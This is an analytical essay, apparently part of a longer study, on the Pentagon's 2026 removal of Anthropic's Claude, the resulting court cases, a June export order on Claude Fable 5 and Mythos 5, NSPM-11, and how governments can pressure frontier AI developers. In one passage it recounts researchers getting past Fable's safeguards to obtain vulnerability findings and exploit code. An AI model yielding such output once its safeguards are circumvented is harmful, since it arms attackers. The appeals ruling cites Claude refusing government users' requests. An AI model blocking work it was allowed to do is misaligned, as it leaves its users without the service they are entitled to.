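Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on 27 February, and by the end of the following week Treasury staff could no longer use Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". As with the SpaceX scorecards in 2025, officials reviewed their reliance on the company after the president had announced the decision.

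Dropping Claude was harder for the military because it was part of other companies' systems as well as the military's own. A Military Times headline on 19 March reported that users found this "not so easy". Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and that some had to rebuild products they sold to the Pentagon.

Two small AI companies, EdgeRunner AI and the 19-employee Smack Technologies, said military interest had surged within weeks, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements for running on secure Pentagon networks, said the same. But in June, three months into the phase-out, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon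 Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said everything on Maven had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. The Korean account of that story puts the delay at about two months, but the BBC's report came only five weeks after the end of August.

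Michael's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. He did not give a cost or say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and he had an interest in showing that the switch was going well. Even so, about seven months is a short time to replace a supplier embedded in classified systems, compared with the other cases. The Air Force did not expect the West Coast launch pad it ordered in 2003 to be ready until 2005. A rival language model can do broadly the same work as Claude once engineers have connected and tested it, whereas a satellite may need changes before it fits another rocket.

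Anthropic also did not fight the changeover. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, but Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models already in service, as Musk had threatened to do with Dragon, because the copies ran on systems beyond its reach. Los Alamos similarly stays in place when its operator leaves. Anthropic could have refused to supply new versions or technical help, which would have hurt the Pentagon more the longer the switch took.

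### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon moved to several suppliers, mainly OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own policy, and the comparison may have been unfair. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a model it was removing, so users may have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with an old Claude.

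One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less happy. This official pays for Claude at home and can do work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. Much of that gap, though, comes from GenAI.mil, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. Another official liked the platform enough to refuse any work that staff had not first run through AI. Neither account is much evidence of whether ChatGPT or Grok is a worse model than Claude for military work.

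The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, seems to have been an exception. On 7 April, a month after the order to remove Anthropic's products, the company announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the NSA and NASA began using it at around the same time. In June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

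White House policy kept shifting. Other agencies also wanted Mythos but had no clear guidance on whether they could use it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The government also ordered Anthropic to suspend two models that month. But in August a Russian technology site reported that the NSA was still secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*). These accounts rely on leaks, and the October stop may have ended the arrangement.

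Anthropic's exception worked like the waivers Boeing received while it was suspended, whether or not anyone signed a waiver for Anthropic. The Pentagon could find other models to sort intelligence reports, but the NSA apparently judged that nothing else was as good for some cyber work. Anthropic won its exception by building something new after the government excluded it, whereas Boeing's waivers were for a rocket and launch pad it already had.

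The exception also made the government look divided. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic was "back on the right side" and "we trust Anthropic". The next day Michael wrote that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

### What each side stood to lose

The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic said that the exclusion could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, so its revenue that year must have been at least $2 billion. The agreement was therefore worth no more than about 5 percent of revenue.

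Losing the agreement alone was unlikely to change Anthropic's mind. The company said that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it could afford to lose the agreement. Threatening to let the agreement lapse in July 2027 would have been even weaker.

The exclusion put much more at risk. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full ban, if it stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the label. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

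If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, that would be thirty times the most Anthropic could earn from the Pentagon agreement in a year. Lin accepted the company's evidence that the measures threatened to cripple it.

*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's claim that the label had already cost it billions. The estimate in the court record is a forecast, and most of the ban never took full effect because Lin suspended it after four weeks. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the label had done little harm, but Lin gave this little weight because most of the ban had been suspended. The growth does suggest that the exclusion, as it operated, did not cripple the company. It is weak evidence about what Hegseth's original ban, which would have covered every military contractor's dealings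 with Anthropic, might have done.

The Pentagon risked disruption during what a federal appeals court called "an active military conflict", and it gave up an AI model its own secretary had praised. But if it had accepted Anthropic's limits, other AI companies might have asked for limits of their own. The Pentagon expected to buy a great deal of AI, so it had a reason to accept a loss on this contract to protect its reputation, as in the Kreps and Wilson model.

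Deterrence of this kind is hard to detect. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, and Google and xAI also took on more Pentagon work. But Hegseth had said before the break that other vendors never raised concerns like Anthropic's, so they might have accepted his terms anyway. Some OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court.

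### Punishment for speaking, or for refusing?

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two supply-chain laws, according to Lawfare's coverage of a July hearing. Lin's court in California handled the challenge under the 2010 law. Challenges under the 2018 law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The early rulings were mixed. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the label under the 2010 law. She said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

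On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government did not contest the second point.

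Lin relied largely on the government's own words to assess its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown because the company was becoming more hostile in the press. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

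The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had given the company a high security clearance while they were in force. Government lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have saved the company. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. A few hours' discussion might have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how the models work. Finally, Lin found that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

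On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the court's reasons: restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions about AI, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

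Unlike Michael's memo, the majority worried about models with too many built-in limits "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, which requires no hostile intent. That is a reasonable fear about AI systems in general, but it is less clear that it distinguished Claude Gov from its competitors, since the refusals at the public health agency came from the commercial version and the two disputed limits were only contractual. At the oral argument in May, Katsas had called the model "unpredictable" and Rao had called it a "black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model.

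Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered suppliers that might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, or extract data. In her view, Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

The timing does not settle which court was right about motive. Amodei refused the terms and criticised them publicly in the same statement on 26 February, so the government could have been responding to either the next day. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the Pentagon's account, because he made the label depend on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term. The breadth of the response supports Anthropic's. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude and perhaps why it would keep Claude out of contractors' military systems. It does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using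 Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to cancel its subscription, and a desire to punish a critic explains both better.

Both courts could therefore be largely right, since they were reviewing different parts of the government's response. The rulings left the parties here:

| What the government did | How it fared in court |
|---|---|
| Stopped the Pentagon's own use of Claude | Neither court required the Pentagon to keep buying it |
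| Labelled Anthropic a risk under the 2018 law | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Labelled Anthropic a risk under the 2010 law | Struck down |
| Told every federal agency to stop using its products | Struck down |
| Told military contractors to end all business with it | Struck down |

The case also shows a legal limit on punishing one firm to deter others. The government has to punish the firm publicly and explain why, and when the offence is mainly a public disagreement, that explanation becomes evidence against the government. Peter Teets was in a stronger legal position in 2003, when he hoped that all contractors would take note of Boeing's suspension, because Boeing had held thousands of a competitor's documents. The Air Force had also followed a procedure that allowed Boeing to get the suspension lifted, whereas Hegseth's designation was permanent.

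### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also argued that the decision conflicted with Lin's. It warned that American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

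The petition was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold while the D.C. Circuit decided. A win for Anthropic could remove the remaining label but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again, and by October other companies were doing the work.

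## What governments can withhold from frontier AI developers

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, but governments can withhold things that matter more to a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). The United States can stop a developer from serving foreigners, and the European Union can restrict its sales in Europe. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the American government also be able to block risky training.

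### No licence to lose

None of the leading American developers holds a licence to operate, so no government can refuse to renew one. The nearest federal scheme is voluntary. Under an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, developers may offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

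Developers have proposed going further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. OpenAI wanted an outside evaluator that could not stop a release, while Anthropic wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. According to The Decoder, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them.

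In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. They had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government would get (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went beyond releases. Its five principles for a law included risk assessments, evaluators working inside the companies and a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. He suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so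 the eventual law may start from a different draft.

Some of these plans would let the government block a model or a training run, but none would give the developer itself a fixed-term license. Even under the stricter plans, a developer whose model passed could keep selling it until the government acted, much as the Bank of England kept its charter unless Parliament gave notice.

### What withholding costs

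| What a government can withhold | Who can do it | What it costs that government | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own contracts | Any government | The service, until a rival takes over | The Pentagon has dropped Anthropic |
| Export permission | The developer's home government | Trust abroad, and perhaps its own access | The United States withheld it for 18 days in June |
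| Access to a market | The EU, or another large market | The use of the model by its own firms and offices | The EU has had the power since August |
| Permission to train or release | No federal agency yet | Later improvements, while rivals abroad continue | Proposed |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

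A fine is probably a more believable threat than restricting a leading model, because European customers would keep the service. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. Restricting the model would hurt the developer more, but European firms would lose a tool that their American competitors still had.

Blocking a training run also does less immediate harm than cutting off a model in use, because no customer loses anything that day. The state gives up a better model later, which may still be a serious loss if a foreign rival keeps training its own. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

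A short block may not hurt the developer much either. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off its next training run by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). But Anthropic chose that delay and could present it as prudence. Investors might react very differently if a regulator imposed a delay on Anthropic alone.

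### Eighteen days in June

The American government has used one of these powers against a model already on general sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. Only selected partners could use Mythos, mainly to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive telling it to stop any foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models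 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, whose parameters anyone can download.

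Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used the other models.

The government began to retreat on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had therefore needed a licence for 18 days, but the requirement applied to exports and had no renewal date.

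Anthropic made concessions to get the order lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and quick warnings about misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or "if circumstances change", in Sobhan's paraphrase of his letter.

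The Pentagon had failed to get concessions from Anthropic in February. One explanation for the different result in June is that the order that month cut off paying customers everywhere, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models. The terms were also easier for Anthropic to accept. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and was already doing some of what it promised. The Pentagon had wanted it to give up two restrictions that Anthropic considered part of its purpose.

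The order also seems to have affected a competitor. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite "optimal". OpenAI had good reason to agree because a rival had just lost its best model, although it might have done so anyway.

American users lost access to the models along with everyone else, and the government restored domestic access first. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. If foreign customers act on that worry, they will depend less on American developers, and Washington will have less to withhold in the future.

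The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build them, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. The order would then be less disruptive at home, which would make the threat to issue it more credible.

### What NSPM-11 changed

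On 5 June, a week before the export order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells the military and intelligence agencies how to avoid them. Jack Shanahan, who founded the military's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum plainly came from the Anthropic dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

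Section 3(b) directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. Most commentators take this to mean companies that keep restricting how the government uses their AI, but the text isn't explicit. One of the section 2 policies forbids agencies to conduct unlawful surveillance, so a developer that refused to help with surveillance could argue that it was following the memorandum. Its opponents would answer that Anthropic's limits also covered lawful surveillance. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that a single refusal isn't enough.

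The order covers subcontractors, which matters because the military used Claude partly through Palantir. The order is a threat of early termination, which agencies can carry out "for convenience", as Britain's Ministry of Defence did with its warhead contractor.

Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense linked the waiver provision to the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. The time limit and reporting requirement make these waivers stricter than the ones Boeing received while the Air Force was suspending it. But the memorandum doesn't say whether an agency may grant another waiver when the first expires. If it may, these waivers would be the closest thing in current American policy to a renewable licence, and they would go to the developers the government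 is least able to refuse, because agencies can't replace their products.

Section 2(c) addresses the fear that a developer might switch off a model during a war. It requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid a developer to turn off a model, but the developer will still be able to if the model runs on its own servers. Read literally, the rule requires agencies to run models on computers the developer can't access, as the Pentagon already did with Claude. But the same sentence allows agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means", so officials could accept a promise instead.

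Neither reading stops a developer from refusing to supply the next version. With models improving so quickly, that is probably the more damaging refusal.

Other sections cover alternatives. Agencies had until early October to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt models from several companies, and to start exchanges for sharing data and models between secure networks. They had until early September to plan enough computing power for national security work, including new high-security facilities. Agencies may develop AI themselves where commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs.

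The clearest progress on this came before the memorandum. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. The government has also ended its reliance on Claude for most classified work, though that also began months before the memorandum. There is less evidence of new public capacity. The computing facilities depend on money from Congress, and Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that the military was still mostly renting its AI.

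The termination rule will have to work through individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who defended the limits on debarment, told Breaking Defense that she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause".

The General Services Administration put a new contract clause on language models into effect for civilian agencies on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service. Its main purpose is to protect government data, so it affects a developer's rules on use only where they conflict with it. All developers that want the business accept the same wording, so the pressure is very different from Hegseth's ultimatum, which was directed at Anthropic.

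### What a government could use instead

A government could turn to a rival developer, but the eight suppliers may include few close substitutes. When Reuters described the proposed Senate bill, it named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models.

The gap also depends on the task. Anthropic's June tests suggest that even a small model may be good enough for routine security work. But the company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and agencies' efforts to keep Mythos are consistent with that. A government may therefore be able to replace a developer for nearly all of its work and still need it for the task the government cares about most.

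The suppliers also share weak points. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that a few giant cloud companies built the computers frontier models run on. Google sells both its own models and access to Anthropic's. If two suppliers depend on the same cloud, a dispute with its owner could affect both.

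Open-weight models offer better protection against withdrawal because the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Kimi K2.7 and many other strong ones are Chinese, which makes them awkward for an American or Indian defence ministry to use. Buyers can test an open-weight model, but they usually can't see the data or code used to train it, so a hidden flaw could be hard to find.

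When the General Services Administration was revising its clause, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that it might exclude open-source AI from federal purchases (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These companies have commercial reasons to want open-source models allowed, but a government that banned the models would lose an alternative that no developer can withdraw.

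A government could also train its own model. Nguyen doubts it could match the leading developers, and describes the United States as a customer of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A smaller model for sorting documents or translating intercepted messages seems much more realistic. Owning the computers may be more useful than owning the model, because the same machines could run an open-weight model, a rival's model or a copy of the incumbent's.

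The Pentagon already has experience with that last option, having kept using its copies of Claude for months after it broke with Anthropic. A contract could guarantee this by letting the government run the last version for a year after the contract ended. Government ownership of nuclear laboratories similarly makes their operators replaceable, but the laboratories' scientists stay and keep improving the weapons, while a copied model does not improve. Developers would charge for the right to keep using a model, and every extra copy gives foreign spies another place to steal it from.

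The software around a model can be harder to replace than the model itself. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, which helps the military choose targets, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to them. The Pentagon could replace Claude inside Maven in months, but replacing Maven would mean moving the data and retraining everyone who uses it. Google was the project's main partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir quickly took over, but the project was a year old then and much less of the military relied on it.

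### One developer or all of them

A government that dropped every leading developer at once would be left with only open-weight models and old copies. In the worked example at the start, refusing everyone could leave the government with a service worth close to zero, so the developers could demand almost the full value of theirs.

Frontier developers could resist a government's conditions only if they acted together. While they compete, a government can impose the same condition on all of them, and each has reason to accept it because the others might. The civilian contract clause works this way, and it is why Hegseth could point to other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The government's position would have been much weaker if OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused the same two uses.

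Equal rules also avoid some of the legal trouble that comes from singling a company out. In June, Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Such rules would protect it from arbitrary treatment and stop its competitors from winning business by accepting fewer limits. But a rule that only the largest developers can afford to follow could reduce the number of competitors, which would weaken the government's ability to threaten any of them.

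A condition on new models can be credible even against the whole industry. If the government required every developer to wait 60 days before using a stronger model to build the next one, it would still have all the models it already used. Developers might object, but they would lose revenue if they retaliated by withdrawing those models.

### Countries without a frontier developer

India has a large market but no frontier developer, so it has fewer things to withhold. It can deny a developer government contracts or bar its models from sale. It can't control exports of a technology that American companies own, and a developer that lost the Indian market would keep its others. A threat to bar a single developer might work, because a competitor could take over its customers. If India barred every leading American developer, Indian companies would probably suffer more than the developers.

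India also depends on the American government. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and use it to build products for clients, including public services, according to Anthropic. The June order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so Indian users would have lost access to the two newest models even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Buying from three American developers protects India in a dispute with one of them, but not if the American government restricts all three.

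India's second supplier should therefore be one that the first supplier's government cannot control. An open-weight model running on computers in India would qualify, because no company or foreign government could switch it off. It would be somewhat worse than the best American model, and India would have to pay for the machines and engineers.

European countries have the same problem, but they belong to a larger market, which gives them more bargaining power. India could gain some of the same power by agreeing on common conditions of sale with other countries, provided that none of them abandoned those conditions to get a new model first.

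### More suppliers, more public capacity or more law

Tillipman sees dependence on single suppliers as the continuing problem behind NSPM-11, and the quickest remedy is to buy from several. The Pentagon found replacements for Claude in about seven months, which it could not have done without other developers near the frontier. Using several suppliers costs more, though, because each needs security clearance and engineers to connect its model. Each also gets a smaller contract, so it has less reason to build anything especially for the government. Laffont and Tirole's pessimism about second suppliers applies where investments made specifically for the government are large, and less to developers that earn most of their money elsewhere and would train the model anyway.

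Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data used to train military AI, and accept that this will be inefficient at first. In their account, the military began giving up its ability to develop technology in the late 1970s because it expected competition to make everything cheaper, but the defence industry then merged into a few dominant firms. They don't suggest that the government stop buying commercial models.

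I find this more persuasive as a way to make switching possible than as a way to replace developers. A government with good engineers can tell whether a rival's model is adequate and move its data without the incumbent's help, but it still needs a rival to switch to.

Legal limits on a government's threats can make them work better, because a firm gives in only if it expects that doing so will end the danger. The June letter let Lutnick restore the restrictions if circumstances changed, so Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its models again. A law that listed the grounds for a refusal, and let a court check them, would give firms more reason to comply. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Nguyen similarly wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into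 law, because that would turn a policy into a credible commitment.

Deciding how much to restrict the government is difficult. In October Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) called it autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Under such a law, the government might have to wait until a danger was too close to prevent.

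Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, argues that rules help only if officials obey them, and he sees growing concern that parts of the Trump administration do not feel bound by what Congress decides. The courts can correct some of this, but Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from its first judge.

### An illustrative licence

Suppose Congress gave each frontier developer a three-year licence to train and release models above a certain capability. If the regulator refused to renew a developer's licence, the developer could release nothing new, but customers could keep using its existing models for another year. The extra year is meant to prevent an immediate crisis like the one that made Louis XVI reverse d'Ormesson's cancellation in 1783.

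**Term.** Like the charter of the first Bank of the United States, the licence would expire unless renewed. The regulator could extend it once, for up to a year, and would have to publish its reasons, unlike the official who quietly gave the Los Alamos operator a one-year extension it had not earned. A three-year term might be too short for a developer to recover the cost of a training run, in which case it would invest less towards the end of the term, as French water companies seem to have done.

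The regulator would start its review 18 months before expiry and announce its decision, with reasons, a year before. That would give rivals time to organise, as Abraham's early announcement did at Los Alamos. It would also reduce the risk of the regulator reaching the deadline without a successor, as Britain did with the British South Africa Company in 1914.

Under a second-supplier rule, no agency could rely on one developer for critical work. A second developer would always do some of that work, perhaps a fifth of it. The two would have different owners and preferably different cloud providers. Separate ownership matters because the Air Force lost its power to punish Boeing once Boeing and Lockheed merged their rocket businesses.

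In a yearly switching drill, each agency would move its critical work to a second supplier for one week and record what broke. Officials would then know how much they depended on their main supplier before any dispute began. They did not know this before the 2025 dispute with SpaceX.

The worked example from the start shows what these parts might be worth. The incumbent provides service worth 100 a year and demands concessions worth 30 a year, so renewing for three years gives the state 210. If the usefulness of the best models grows by 40 percent a year, a replacement six months behind is worth 1/√1.4 as much as the incumbent, or about 85 a year. An unprepared state takes seven months to switch, as the Pentagon did, and gets service worth 20 a year in the meantime. A state that has practised takes one month and gets service worth 50 a year during the switch.

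| How far behind the replacement is | Its value per year | Most the firm can extract per year, unprepared state | Most the firm can extract per year, practised state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91.9 | 22.1 | 9.2 |
| 6 months | 84.5 | 28.0 | 16.4 |
| 12 months | 71.4 | 38.6 | 29.2 |

If the replacement is six months behind, even the unprepared state does slightly better by refusing, 216 against 210. If it is a year behind, the unprepared state gets only 184 by refusing, so the firm can ignore its threat. The practised state gets 212 or 213 by refusing, just enough to make its threat credible. Faster progress makes every delay more damaging. If usefulness doubled each year, a replacement six months behind would be worth about as little as one a year behind is here.

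Even if the agency lost the whole service for that week, the drill would cost less than 2 a year. Keeping a second supplier would cost about 7 a year, which is the 20 assumed in the first example spread over this shorter term. Together they would cost nearly 9 a year and, for a replacement six months behind, lower the firm's ceiling by between 11 and 12. The gain is small, and the state gets all of it only if the firm would otherwise have taken as much as it could. The gain would be much larger for work that can't tolerate seven bad months, such as wartime intelligence.

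In the table, the quality of the second supplier also appears to matter as much as practice. If the replacement is twelve months behind instead of six, the practised state loses slightly more bargaining power than it gained from the drill and second contract. An expensive licence could cause this delay by discouraging smaller developers that might have caught up. The regulator could reduce the risk by setting the capability threshold high enough to exempt them, and by letting them train on public computers until they reach it.
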